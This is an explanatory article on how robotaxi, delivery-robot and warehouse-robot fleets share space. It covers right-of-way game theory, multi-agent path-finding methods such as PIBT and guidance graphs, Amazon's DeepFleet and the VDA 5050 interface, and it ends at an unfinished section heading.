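# Rules for robotaxis, delivery robots and warehouse robot fleets

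## What are these fleets, and why do they need shared rules?

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself with no human driver on board. A delivery robot is a small wheeled robot that carries goods on sidewalks and crosswalks; many US laws call it a personal delivery device. A warehouse robot moves shelves, bins or pallets inside a warehouse. Companies run these machines in fleets. A fleet is all the machines that one operator runs with shared software and support staff, and the operator is the company responsible for what they do. The machines share lanes, curbs, sidewalks and aisles with each other and with people, so they need rules for who may use a space and who goes first.

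The fleets vary widely in size. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and the leading operator in the United States, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Meeting that target would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks, so the plan is probably better read as an ambition than as a forecast.

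Coco Robotics of Los Angeles was running roughly 1,000 delivery robots across the United States and Europe in April 2026, according to Gioino (2026), in *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*. Its competitor Serve Robotics may have more than 2,000, but that figure comes from a machine-written Chinese news item, DoNews' *Serve Robotics与Grubhub合作启动三城机器人配送* (2026), and deserves some caution.

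Warehouse robots far outnumber both robotaxis and delivery robots. Amazon announced its millionth in mid-2025, when its robots worked in more than 300 buildings. By November 2026 the total was "well over a million, maybe even 1.5 million", according to a loose estimate by Koetsier (2026) in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*. If the first million are all still in service, the average building has roughly 3,000 robots, not far short of Waymo's entire fleet.

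### How one machine finds its way

A robotaxi's software repeats the same cycle many times a second. In the first step, perception, it turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "cyclist". It also matches the sensor data against a stored map to locate the car. In the next step, prediction, the software works out several paths each moving object might take over the next few seconds and gives each path a probability. A cyclist near a corner might get 70% for riding straight on and 30% for turning. In the planning step, the software compares possible paths for the car, rejects those that come too close to anything, and scores the rest for progress, comfort and legality. The car follows the best path until the next cycle. Some newer systems use one large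 neural network to do the same jobs.

Prediction and planning are hard to separate because the robotaxi's actions and the other driver's actions depend on each other. This causes most of the difficulty over right of way.

A delivery robot does much the same at walking pace, on ground that cities have mapped badly or not at all. Coco's robots log every obstacle they meet, and the software gives each entry an expiry time. A toppled e-scooter might stay on the fleet's map for six hours and a construction site for a week. The next robot to pass checks whether the obstacle is still there, and if it is, the entry may stay longer. Warehouse robots can often manage with less prediction. Many navigate by coded markers on the floor, and a program called a fleet manager assigns their tasks and routes and settles conflicts between them. Because the program has already assigned their routes, the robots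 have little need to guess where others will go. Amazon likens its coordinating software, DeepFleet, to a traffic management system for a congested city.

Every one of these machines eventually meets a situation that its software cannot resolve. A robotaxi can then request remote assistance, which is advice or confirmation from a distant human while the vehicle continues to drive itself. If that fails, the car should reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state for a vehicle that cannot continue its trip. It should also do so when conditions take it outside its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours for which its maker designed it and in which the authorities permit it to drive. Stopping usually protects the passenger, but the stopped car can block a bus behind it. Remote assistance also depends on having enough people available to answer.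 Stumpf points out that Waymo's expansion will require remote staff as well as cars. The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 left large numbers of Waymo cars standing in the street at once.

### Street, sidewalk and warehouse floor

The machines share a lot of technology, but the places where they work differ much more, and those differences decide what kind of rule is possible. The table describes the usual position in the United States.

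| | Robotaxi | Delivery robot | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the space | Cities, counties and states | Mostly cities | The company that runs the site, or its landlord |
| Who writes the rules | State legislatures and agencies, with cities in charge of many curbs and signs | State legislatures and city councils, which do not always agree | The company, within workplace-safety law |
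| Who else is there | Drivers, cyclists, pedestrians, police and fire crews, other fleets | Pedestrians, wheelchair users, blind people, scooters, other fleets | Trained workers, sometimes robots of other makers |
| Who can remove a machine | The operator's staff, police or a tow crew; a state agency can withdraw a whole fleet's permission | The operator's staff, or a passer-by who drags it aside; a city or state can end the service | The company's own staff, at once |

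In a warehouse, one company controls nearly everything in the table. It picks the robots, trains the people and draws the lines on the floor, and it can change these decisions for each area. For example, Amazon says its Proteus robot can move safely around employees in open parts of a site, but Reuters reported in *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in $12 billion Europe push* (2026) that the version in service in June 2026 ran only in dock areas, at 25 US sites. Amazon could keep the robot in those areas or use it elsewhere on a site without asking a legislature.

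No one has that kind of control over a street. A robotaxi operator can reprogram its own cars overnight, but it doesn't control the cyclists, fire engines and competitors' cars around them.

The sidewalk is public too, and much of it is in poor condition. In the Abbot Kinney neighborhood of Venice Beach, Gioino reports, old sidewalks have 14-inch curbs and lack curb cuts, the small ramps between sidewalk and road. Coco's map data showed that ramps at three places would connect the whole neighborhood, and Los Angeles built them. A more capable robot might have climbed the curbs or found a way around them, but that would not have helped people in wheelchairs, and only the city could build the ramps. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) describes some cities exploring data-sharing and revenue from the robots in return for the use of their sidewalks.

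### Norm, permission, monitoring, sanction

These four words recur throughout the subject, and people often say "regulation" for all of them at once, which hides some useful differences.

A norm is a rule or convention that the parties expect each other to follow, whether or not it is law. On a busy sidewalk, for example, walkers keep right because they expect people coming the other way to do so too.

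A permission is a grant from an owner or authority that lets a machine use a given space at given times and under given conditions, such as a city permit for delivery robots. It determines whether a robot may be on the sidewalk, but doesn't necessarily specify who steps aside when the robot meets a stroller.

Monitoring means gathering information about what the machines do, by or for someone who can act on it. The California Public Utilities Commission, which authorizes robotaxi companies to carry passengers, collects trip data from them. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the data for September 2026 show a record 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state. The data also show that nearly half of the miles carried no passenger, which riders could not have noticed but which matters to anyone who manages road space.

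A sanction is a penalty for breaking a rule, such as a citation, a smaller permitted fleet or a lost permit. California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed a severe one on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. According to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026), the department acted because three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 on 5 November, and another tried the next day to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The ban lasts until Waymo supplies enough evidence that its cars detect and respond to such situations.

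In those incidents, it was clear that cars should stay out of closed lanes and behind the police. The cars failed to do so, and the remedy is to improve them, which the sanction gives Waymo a reason to do quickly. Other failures can occur between two machines that both work perfectly.

### Two cars at a one-lane gap

Suppose two cars approach a gap from opposite ends and only one can pass at a time. Each must go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the car that goes scores 3 and the car that waits scores 2, because it gets through a few seconds later. If both wait, neither gets through and each scores 0. If both go, they collide and each scores −10. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough proportions matter.

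| | Other car goes | Other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **This car goes** | −10 each | 3 for this car, 2 for the other |
| **This car waits** | 2 for this car, 3 for the other | 0 each |

There are two good outcomes, one in which the car from the north goes and the car from the south waits, and the reverse. Both are equilibria, meaning that neither car could do better by changing only its own choice. But if nothing distinguishes the cars and both run the same software, they will behave alike. It would be disastrous if both always went and useless if both always waited. The only equilibrium in which they behave alike is one where each goes with some probability *p*.

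We can find *p*, the probability that each car goes, by comparing the average results of going and waiting. Going yields 3 when the other car waits and −10 when it goes, for an average of 3(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 3 − 13*p*. Waiting yields 2 when the other car goes and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2*p*. A car will mix the two choices only if they are equally good, and setting 3 − 13*p* equal to 2*p* gives *p* = 0.2. The cars therefore collide 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, both wait 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, and one goes while the other waits in the remaining 32%. The average result for each car is 0.4.

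If the rule is that the car driving uphill goes first, one car gets 3 and the other gets 2 at every meeting. A car that drives uphill half the time then averages 2.5, more than six times as much as it would without a rule. Even a car that always drove downhill, and so always waited, would get 2 each time. The rule needs no enforcement in this game, because a car that goes when it should wait gets −10 instead of 2, and one that waits when it should go gets 0 instead of 3. A rule that the car driving downhill goes first would work equally well.

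To test whether better engineering would get the cars out of this, we can vary how bad a clash is. If each car loses *c* when both go, the same calculation gives *p* = 3/(5 + *c*) and an average of 6/(5 + *c*).

| Cost to each car if both go | Chance that each goes | Both go | Both wait | Average without a rule | Average with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (excellent brakes, a lost moment) | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
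| 10 | 20% | 4% | 64% | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 100 (a serious crash) | 2.9% | 0.08% | 94% | 0.06 | 2.5 |

Excellent brakes help, but they leave the cars at 1.0, and the cars now get in each other's way a quarter of the time. The bottom row is closer to how a cautious company would weigh a real crash, and there the cars hardly ever collide but also hardly ever move. Better sensors can make a convention usable, since a car can't follow a rule about slopes unless it can measure them. But "uphill first" and "downhill first" remain equally good, however precisely a car can measure the slope, the width of the gap and the other car's speed.

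Both sides also have to follow the same rule. Suppose one operator programs its cars with "uphill first" and a competitor chooses "downhill first". Each rule works well within its own fleet, but when cars from the two fleets meet, half the time both go and half the time both wait, for an average of −5, much worse than having no rule. A single operator can set the rule for all its own machines, which is roughly the situation in a warehouse, but on a street somebody has to set one rule for every operator's machines.

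Some conflicts over space are different. A robotaxi may gain by stopping in a bus lane to pick up a passenger, no matter what everyone else does. A shared expectation will not prevent this, so monitoring and sanctions are needed.

### Could capable machines settle it case by case?

There is a serious argument that the details this game leaves out would solve the problem. One car is usually nearer the gap, already moving, or able to pull over. If a car's software correctly predicts that the other will go, waiting gets it 2 and going gets it −10, so it waits. Human drivers settle who goes first with a wave or a flash of the headlights, and machines could do so by radio. Fixed rules can also give the wrong car priority. If the uphill car is a small hatchback beside a passing place and the downhill one is a loaded truck that cannot easily reverse, the hatchback should give way, regardless of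 any rule about slopes.

Much of this is right, particularly the part about trucks. But "whoever is nearer goes first" is itself a norm, and it works only if both cars' software applies it and measures "nearer" the same way. It also rewards committing early, so an operator could tune its cars to push forward a little sooner and get the 3 more often, until its competitors did the same. Messages need a rule too, because two cars can both announce that they are going, and the rule must then settle whose message counts.

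Sharing information about obstacles is easier than agreeing on who goes first. Coco now passes its obstacle data to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people, which warns users about 10 meters before a hazard and lets them report when it has gone. The partnership, which Gioino traces to a European Union grant in Helsinki, did not require a traffic rule. The data can be used to alert both a blind pedestrian and a robot to a scooter lying across the sidewalk, but it doesn't determine which of them should pass first.

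Hardly anyone doubts that machines can follow conventions, or that one company's machines can share their own. The disagreement is over whether machines from different companies, as they encounter each other and people, would settle on the same conventions without anyone setting them, and how many standoffs and minor collisions would happen first.

The most direct way to test whether fleets need a common rule would be to compare how two cars from the same operator and two cars from different operators handle meeting at narrow places with no priority sign. The case for a common rule would be much weaker if the mixed pairs had no more standoffs and hard braking than the others, and stronger if they had more and a priority sign removed the difference. It would also help to know whether standoffs decline from one software release to the next while the law stays the same. The November freeway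 incidents help little because there was nothing to negotiate at a closed lane, and monthly ride counts don't show which car gave way.

Robotaxis should meet each other more often as fleets grow. On a fixed set of streets, the number of meetings rises roughly with the square of the number of cars, so a fleet five times as large would have about 25 times as many. The real increase will be smaller because Waymo is also expanding to new areas. It opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on a single day in October 2026, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). The number of meetings between competitors' cars depends on how many cars the other companies put on the same streets.

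## How does a warehouse keep thousands of robots from blocking each other?

A single fleet manager usually routes every robot on a warehouse floor, so the robots don't compete for right of way. Planning the routes is still a hard computing problem, because a large floor can hold a couple of thousand robots and almost every route crosses others.

Researchers call the problem multi-agent path finding. *Optimization of Edge Directions and Weights for Mixed Guidance Graphs* (Zhang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) models the floor as a grid of cells. Every robot has a start cell and a goal cell, and time advances in equal steps. Two robots collide if they arrive in the same cell at the same step, or if they swap cells, since they would have to pass through each other. A solution is a set of paths without collisions, and a shorter total length is better. In a working warehouse, a robot that reaches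 its goal immediately gets a new one, so the planning never finishes. The usual score for this "lifelong" version is throughput, the number of goals the whole fleet reaches per step.

In the simplest model, a robot can move in one of four directions or wait, so it has five choices at each step. Two robots have 25 possible combinations of moves, three have 125, and a hundred have 5<sup>100</sup>, or about 8 × 10<sup>69</sup>. Many of these combinations contain a collision and can be ruled out, but far too many remain. Exact methods avoid listing them all. Conflict-based search, for example, plans each robot's path separately, looks for a collision, and then tries each way of removing it. But *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods do not scale to hundreds of robots. Large warehouses instead use fast planners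 and accept plans that are not the best possible.

### Planning one robot at a time

The oldest shortcut is prioritized planning. The software puts the robots in order and finds the best path for the first as if the floor were empty. It records that path in a reservation table showing which robot will occupy each cell at each step. It then finds the best path for the second robot that avoids every reservation, adds that path to the table, and does the same for each remaining robot. The table must also record moves between cells, to prevent two adjacent robots from trying to swap places.

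Suppose an aisle one robot wide has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east, with a cross-aisle at each end. Robot A is in cell 2 and must get to the cell just south of cell 5. Robot B is in cell 4 and must get to cell 1. They are heading toward each other, and A comes first in the order.

| Step | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 2 | cell 4 |
| 1 | cell 3 | cell 5 |
| 2 | cell 4 | just north of cell 5 |
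| 3 | cell 5 | waits |
| 4 | just south of cell 5 (goal) | cell 5 |
| 5 to 8 | | cells 4, 3, 2 and 1 (goal) |

B backs out, lets A pass and arrives at step 8. On an empty floor, it could have arrived at step 3. The computing is now manageable, because a search that looks 20 steps ahead on a floor of 1,000 cells covers at most 20,000 combinations of cell and step per robot, or two million for a hundred robots.

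Planning the robots' paths one at a time, in order, can fail even when a solution exists. If the east end of the aisle is closed and A's goal is cell 5, A's path runs through every cell that B could retreat to, so B has no path and the planner fails. A could back out, let B leave, and then go in, but the planner can't find this solution because it never reconsiders A's path.

Plans for a whole trip also become outdated when goals keep changing. Zhang and colleagues credit Silver (2005) with limiting the reservations to a window of a few steps, and Li and colleagues (2021) with a more general version called rolling-horizon replanning. In this version, the planner finds collision-free paths for the next *w* steps, the robots carry out the first *h*, and the planner runs again. Zhang and colleagues used *w* = 5 and *h* = 2 in their experiments.

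A short planning window keeps each calculation small but misses conflicts just beyond it. With a five-step window, two robots that enter a 12-cell aisle from opposite ends reach cells 6 and 7 without colliding, so the first plan has both enter. By the time the conflict appears in a later plan, one robot has to reverse a long way.

### Priority inheritance with backtracking

A planner that looks only one step ahead can still clear most jams. Okumura and colleagues published the best-known method of this kind, priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT), in 2019. At every step, PIBT takes the robots in order of priority and gives each the unclaimed neighboring cell that brings it closest to its goal. If a robot of lower priority is standing in that cell, PIBT moves that robot next, and it temporarily inherits the higher priority so that it can push others aside in turn. If the robot in the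 way can't go anywhere, it stays put, and PIBT backtracks to the robot behind it, which must try its next-best cell.

Suppose A is in cell 2 of the open aisle and B is in cell 3, facing each other, and A has higher priority. A's best move is into cell 3, so B inherits A's priority and must leave. B would prefer to move into cell 2, but the robots can't swap places, so it backs into cell 4. This repeats at each step until A has pushed B out of the aisle. If B had a third robot behind it, and that robot had a fallen pallet behind it, neither robot could move out of the way, so A would wait or turn round.

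Suppose four robots fill a two-by-two block of cells, and each needs the next cell clockwise. If a robot may enter only an empty cell, none of them can ever move. This is a deadlock, a state in which each robot waits for another. PIBT gives the first robot the second one's cell. The second inherits the first's priority and takes the third's cell, the third takes the fourth's, and the fourth takes the cell that the first is leaving. No two robots swap places or end up in the same cell, so all four move at once.

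PIBT keeps the same robots from losing every time by raising a robot's priority at each step and lowering it when the robot reaches its goal, as *winPIBT* (2019) explains. Every robot therefore has the highest priority at some point, and the robot with the highest priority always gets through, provided that every cell lies on a loop, a condition set out in *Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024). A dead end doesn't meet this condition. Suppose robot B is in the closed end of an aisle, and robot A, which has higher priority, is outside it and heading for B's cell. A blocks B's only way out and doesn't back up, and because both priorities rise by one at each step, A's always stays higher. *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem* (2022) identifies this unchanging order as the reason PIBT can't clear dead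 ends.

Zhang and colleagues found, largely by accident, that giving priority to the robot nearest its goal made deadlocks much rarer on simulated floors with bottlenecks that robots can't bypass. It also reduced livelocks, in which robots keep moving without making progress. This rule would not free A and B, because A is one cell from its goal and would still go first.

Another difficulty is that many real robots can only drive forward or turn on the spot, and a turn takes time. If one of the four robots in the block faces the wrong way, its cell will still be occupied at the next step, and the whole chain of moves behind it fails. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) proposes a modified PIBT for this reason. PIBT is attractive because it is fast, but it is also greedy. The top robot takes its best step even if that delays everyone else, and *Anytime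 Single-Step MAPF Planning with Anytime PIBT* (2025) notes that the resulting plans can be arbitrarily bad.

### Traffic laws instead of plans

Another approach is to set some rules in advance and let each robot plan for itself within them. Shoham and Tennenholtz called such rules social laws in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). They had in mind a Stanford project for about a hundred robots in one building, each with a different programmer. They thought a single planner would be unrealistic and constant negotiation wasteful. For example, if every robot keeps to the right, the robots avoid head-on collisions without a central controller or messages to each other.

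Their test case was a square grid with *n* cells on each side. Under their first law, all the robots move constantly along one snaking loop through every cell, so they can't collide even if they have no sensors. But on a grid of 100 by 100, a robot whose goal is the cell directly behind it must travel 9,999 steps.

The second law requires robots that can detect others one cell away. It lays a coarser grid of main roads over the floor, with rows alternating between rightward and leftward traffic and columns between downward and upward. At junctions, the first robot to arrive goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the column goes first. A robot may change direction only a few times on the main roads, and inside each block it must follow a prescribed route. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that no collisions occur and that a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty floor takes at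 most about *t* + 2*n* steps, so a trip of *n* steps could take up to about three times as long.

More familiar rules did worse. The researchers observed that giving way to the right quickly produces deadlocks. When four robots reach a crossing together, each has another on its right, so they all wait.

The guarantee holds only when the floor is almost empty. The proof requires far fewer robots than the grid has rows, and even a later law for busier floors allows fewer than *n* robots on *n*² cells, which is under 1% of the cells on a grid of 100 by 100. Modern warehouses are far more crowded. A side result is more relevant today. If robots can stop and start again easily, a simpler law brings travel times close to those on an empty floor, and the paper suggests that quick acceleration might help more than a sophisticated communication scheme.

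Shoham and Tennenholtz also studied how hard it is for a computer to find a useful law, meaning one that always leaves each robot a legal plan for getting between any two of a chosen set of important states, whatever the others legally do. Such a law must be strict enough to keep other robots from spoiling the plan, but loose enough to allow the moves the plan needs. Finding a useful law, or establishing that there is none, is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, with time growing only as a power of the problem's size. The two researchers did find fast methods for restricted cases, such as robots made up of nearly independent components that few laws affect.

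The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because a designer needs to find the law only once. For floors with obstacles, *On the Automatic Synthesis of Social Laws for Mobile Robots* (Benyitzhak and Tennenholtz, 1997) gives an algorithm that generates useful laws for any grid that is "2-connected", which roughly means that no single blocked cell would cut the floor in two. Dead ends, which also make route planning harder, violate this condition.

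### One-way aisles and expensive cells

Today's warehouse software mostly combines the two approaches. A planner moves the robots, and the map it works from has traffic rules built in.

The strict kind of rule makes aisles one-way, which prevents robots from meeting head-on but forces them to take detours. For example, if an aisle is 10 moves long, the next parallel aisle is 3 moves away, and traffic flows round the block, a robot that needs the cell immediately behind it must drive all the way round, making 25 moves instead of 1.

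The softer kind assigns a penalty to each move. If the penalty is 1 for driving with the flow and 5 for driving against it, the planner will send a robot one cell against the flow to avoid a detour. If the penalty for driving against the flow is 30, it will choose the detour. Penalties for waiting or driving in a crowded area can also make robots spread out. *Guidance Graph Optimization for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls a map with these penalties a guidance graph and uses a computer to find the penalties by trial and error. The computer simulates the fleet under many sets of penalties, keeps the sets that give high throughput and varies them again. This method produced maps for as many as 3,000 simulated robots. Earlier, hand-drawn "highways" had made planning faster but often made the paths worse.

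Penalties discourage robots from driving against the flow, but some still do, and a head-on meeting is slow to undo when every turn takes time. In their 2026 paper, Zhang, Bhatt and colleagues therefore let the computer choose directions as well as penalties. The table gives goals reached per step with PIBT as the planner, averaged over 50 simulations of each floor.

| Simulated floor | Robots | No guidance | Hand-drawn one-way pattern | Best learned prices | Best learned directions and prices |
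|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 400 | 2.04 | 3.20 | 4.08 | 4.42 |
| Open floor | 1,000 | 6.35 | 12.79 | 19.39 | 18.51 |
| Scattered obstacles | 400 | 1.65 | 1.95 | 3.00 | 3.80 |
| Small rooms | 1,500 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.36 | 1.54 |

On the warehouse floor, changing the map more than doubled throughput with the same robots and planner. One-way aisles helped most where space was tight. On the open floor, where robots can go around each other, adjusting route weights alone worked slightly better. Among the small rooms, the hand-drawn one-way pattern did slightly worse than no pattern. About 70% of the connections in the best warehouse map ran one way, and some lanes stayed open in both directions.

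A stronger planner depends less on one-way aisles but still needs guidance. With guidance and rolling-horizon replanning, 220 robots on the same warehouse floor reached 5.11 goals per step, a higher rate than 400 robots reached with PIBT, though the runs took about 11 times as much processor time. Without guidance, this planner failed in all 50 runs, with over half the robots standing still at once. It also failed every time with the hand-drawn pattern. This is probably the best evidence that rules are useful even where nobody's interests conflict. A well-chosen direction of travel prevents many jams without the planner having to foresee them, which matters because no planner can look far enough ahead to foresee every jam.

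The rules can change as traffic changes during the day. *Online Guidance Graph Optimization for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2024) reports higher throughput for two planners on four simulated floors when the weights that steer robots toward or away from each route were updated to match current traffic. According to *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations* (2026), a paper from Amazon Robotics, good settings also depend on the building's layout, the number of robots and how densely goods are stored. No formula predicts throughput from the settings, so engineers normally run a new series of slow simulations for each site. The paper instead proposes changing the settings slightly, measuring the effect on throughput, and adjusting them accordingly.

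### A competition, and planners that AI wrote

The League of Robot Runners is a competition for this kind of software. *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings* (2024) describes its early rounds, in which the software was given the robots' goals and only had to plan their paths, on ten hidden problems. In the combined track of the 2024 round, the software also decided which robot did which task, with one second of computing time per step.

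Eder and colleagues took five problems from that round, all on one simulated floor with 819 usable cells, and gave them to OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The agent wrote a planner, ran it in simulation, studied where robots got stuck and rewrote the code, with occasional direction from people. The work took 42 hours and cost about $700. The researchers then ran the final planner eight times on each problem against the top two entries of 2024, on identical hardware with 16 processor cores. The table converts their totals into tasks per step.

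| Robots | Share of cells occupied | Better of the two 2024 entries | AI-written planner | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 1.15 | 1.23 | 7% |
| 200 | 24% | 2.03 | 2.26 | 11% |
| 400 | 49% | 2.98 | 3.31 | 11% |
| 700 | 85% | 2.61 | 2.79 | 7% |
| 800 | 98% | 1.58 | 2.13 | 35% |

The AI-written planner did best on every problem, and its lead was largest when the floor was nearly full. Yet the right-hand planner finished fewer tasks per step with 800 robots than with 400. Past some density, an extra robot mainly gets in the way of the others, and the better software reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it. A warehouse owner whose floor is that crowded should remove some robots.

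The first attempt at 800 robots used standard PIBT and completed only 54 tasks in 2,000 steps. The agent then had waiting robots turn in advance toward their next move, which raised the total to about 2,400. Trying more plans per step and scoring moves by short simulations raised it above 4,000. Eder and colleagues compared the planner with opponents from 2024, and the organizers had not yet released later entries. The agent had also developed the planner on the same floor used for the test, though after retuning it did nearly as well on a new layout.

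The other test was closer to a real site. KNAPP, an Austrian maker of warehouse systems, supplied detailed simulations of six floors like those of its customers, with irregular lanes, robots that sweep into the next lane as they turn, and movements that start and finish at different times. On the largest floor, with 65 robots, the AI-written program completed 775 orders an hour, 59% more than the 488 completed by KNAPP's software, which the company had tuned for that floor. The gains on the other five floors were mostly larger but mean less, because KNAPP had not tuned its software for them.

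To prevent deadlock, this program picks a set of safe positions on the floor before the robots start, with more positions than robots. It approves a movement only if the space the robot will sweep through is clear of every other movement in progress and all the robots could still get back to safe positions afterward. The first condition keeps a late robot from causing a collision. If the oldest outstanding job has waited too long, normal traffic stops and the robots return to their safe positions. They then shuffle like the tiles of a sliding puzzle until the delayed robot reaches its goal. Eder and colleagues proved that, under stated assumptions, every job eventually gets done unless someone withdraws or replaces it.

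The first version enforced this guarantee so strictly that the robots moved nearly one at a time and completed almost no orders, like the snaking loop of 1995. The agent spent most of its 178 hours of development finding out how freely the robots could move without breaking the guarantee. The product is ordinary code, so no AI model runs while the robots are moving, but according to the paper, the code is tangled and hard for developers to audit or change. That is a drawback for a company that has to explain to its staff why the robots jammed.

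### Amazon's DeepFleet

DeepFleet is a group of neural networks that Amazon trained to predict how robots will move. Amazon wrote the robots' software, so it could in principle simulate them instead. But it says that simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing, and that its planners already use all the time available. A trained network can estimate the coming traffic quickly.

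*DeepFleet* (2025), a technical paper from Amazon Robotics, compares four designs for models that predict how warehouse robots will move. The researchers trained all four on the recorded positions, headings, loads and goals of robots in working warehouses. They tested the models on seven days of records from seven floors that they had kept out of the training data. Each model predicted 60 seconds of movement, which the researchers compared with what the robots had done.

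| Design | What the model works from | Parameters | Training data, robot-hours | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | Each robot and its nearest neighbors, cells and objects | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot plus the whole floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | The floor as a picture, one pixel per cell | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 187% |
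| Graph-floor | The floor as a network of connected cells | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

The position error is the average distance between predicted and actual paths, adjusted for robots that took the right path at a slightly different pace. The congestion error is the relative error in predicting the share of travel time that robots lose to traffic. If a trip takes 100 seconds but would take 80 with no other robots in the way, that share is 20%, and an error of 3.4% means predicting about 19.3% or 20.7%. The robot-centric model's predicted positions are therefore often off by several meters, but it still predicts congestion very well, which is probably more useful.

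Its success also suggests that jams are largely local. The model uses data on the 30 nearest robots and beats much larger models that use data on the whole floor, although the four models differ so much in size and training data that the comparison is rough. It also still uses the old idea of reserving cells. After the network predicts each robot's next action, a simple program goes through the robots in turn, reserves the cells they need, and makes a robot wait if another has already reserved one.

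None of this measures whether the robots reach their destinations sooner. When Amazon announced DeepFleet in June 2025, it said the system would improve the fleet's travel time by 10%. It later described a 10% gain in the "efficiency" of robot deployments, which may not be the same measure, and it didn't explain in either account how it measured the gain. The figure is plausible, given the gains from guidance in simulation. But the later account also describes predicting congestion as the models' initial use and assigning tasks and destinations as a longer-term goal, so it is hard to tell which part of the system produced the gain. A trial that switched DeepFleet on and off at matched sites would show how much it shortens travel times, and Amazon is well placed to run one. The prediction errors come from real warehouses, but the 10% is Amazon's own claim, and every throughput figure for the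 other planners comes from simulation.

### One owner, one map, obedient robots

In the head-on aisle, robot B lost five steps so that A could pass. The company that owns both robots cares only about how the fleet performs as a whole, so it has no reason to program B to resist. If A and B belonged to competitors, B's owner might want to be paid for the delay. A single owner can also limit the number of robots when the floor is too full.

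Having a single map matters almost as much. The software knows every cell of the floor, including which aisles are dead ends, and the learned directions and routing weights suit that particular floor. If dead ends cause deadlocks, the owner can move a rack to open them up.

All of these methods depend on robots obeying the rules. A reservation works only if nothing enters the cell without one. Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that every robot obeys the law, and they left open how much damage a few disobedient robots could do. The assumption is easy to defend within one fleet, because the robots run the owner's code and the remaining problems are mostly breakdowns and dropped boxes. It is harder to defend when a worker walks across the floor or a second manufacturer's robots arrive with their own fleet manager. Engineers have also proposed reservation tables for road intersections, where pedestrians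 and most drivers would have no way to reserve a cell.

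## How do warehouse robots of different makers share a floor with each other and with workers?

Suppose a warehouse has pallet robots from one manufacturer and bin robots from another, each with its own fleet manager. Both programs plan well, but each records its aisle reservations only in its own table. One sends a pallet robot into the west end of a narrow aisle, and a few seconds later the other sends a bin robot into the east end. The robots' sensors stop them before they touch, and then each waits for the other to move.

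Each fleet's planner lacks information that only the other has, so better planning within either fleet would not help. The owner could put every robot under one fleet manager, connect the two managers, or have all the robots report where they are.

### One fleet manager for every make

VDA 5050 is a message format for owners who want a single program, the fleet manager, to direct robots of any make. Two German industry associations, VDA for cars and VDMA for machinery, developed it together. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) sets out the current version, 3.0.0.

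The fleet manager sends each robot an order, which is a list of points on the floor (nodes) and the connections between them (edges), each marked as released or not released. The robot may drive only the released stretch, called the base, and must stop at its last node unless the fleet manager has released more by then. The fleet manager can change the rest of the route, called the horizon, at any time. It can't change the base, because a wireless message may arrive late or never, so it has to assume that the robot has already driven every released stretch. It can cancel a whole order, but the specification treats cancellation as unreliable for the same reason.

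The robot reports its last node, the nodes still ahead, any errors, and its position if it can determine it. It sends these state messages whenever something relevant changes and at least every 30 seconds. If the connection drops, the robot finishes the released part of its route, called the base, and stops. Shorter releases limit how far a robot can travel while out of contact, but they make it brake more often when updates arrive late.

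Version 3.0 is the first to account for robots that choose their own paths, according to VDA (2026). For these robots, the fleet manager can draw zones on the map that are closed, have a speed limit or have a set direction of travel, like the one-way aisles in the previous section. A robot must request permission to enter a release zone, and that permission can expire. If it expires or the fleet manager withdraws it while the robot is inside, the robot stops, continues or leaves, depending on how the zone was set up. After withdrawing permission, the fleet manager must assume the robot still has it until the robot confirms the withdrawal.

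VDA 5050 doesn't specify how to route robots or decide which one goes first. It makes the fleet manager responsible for resolving deadlocks but gives no method for doing so. It also defines no messages between fleet managers, so two of them could comply fully and still send their robots into the same aisle.

### Negotiation between fleet managers

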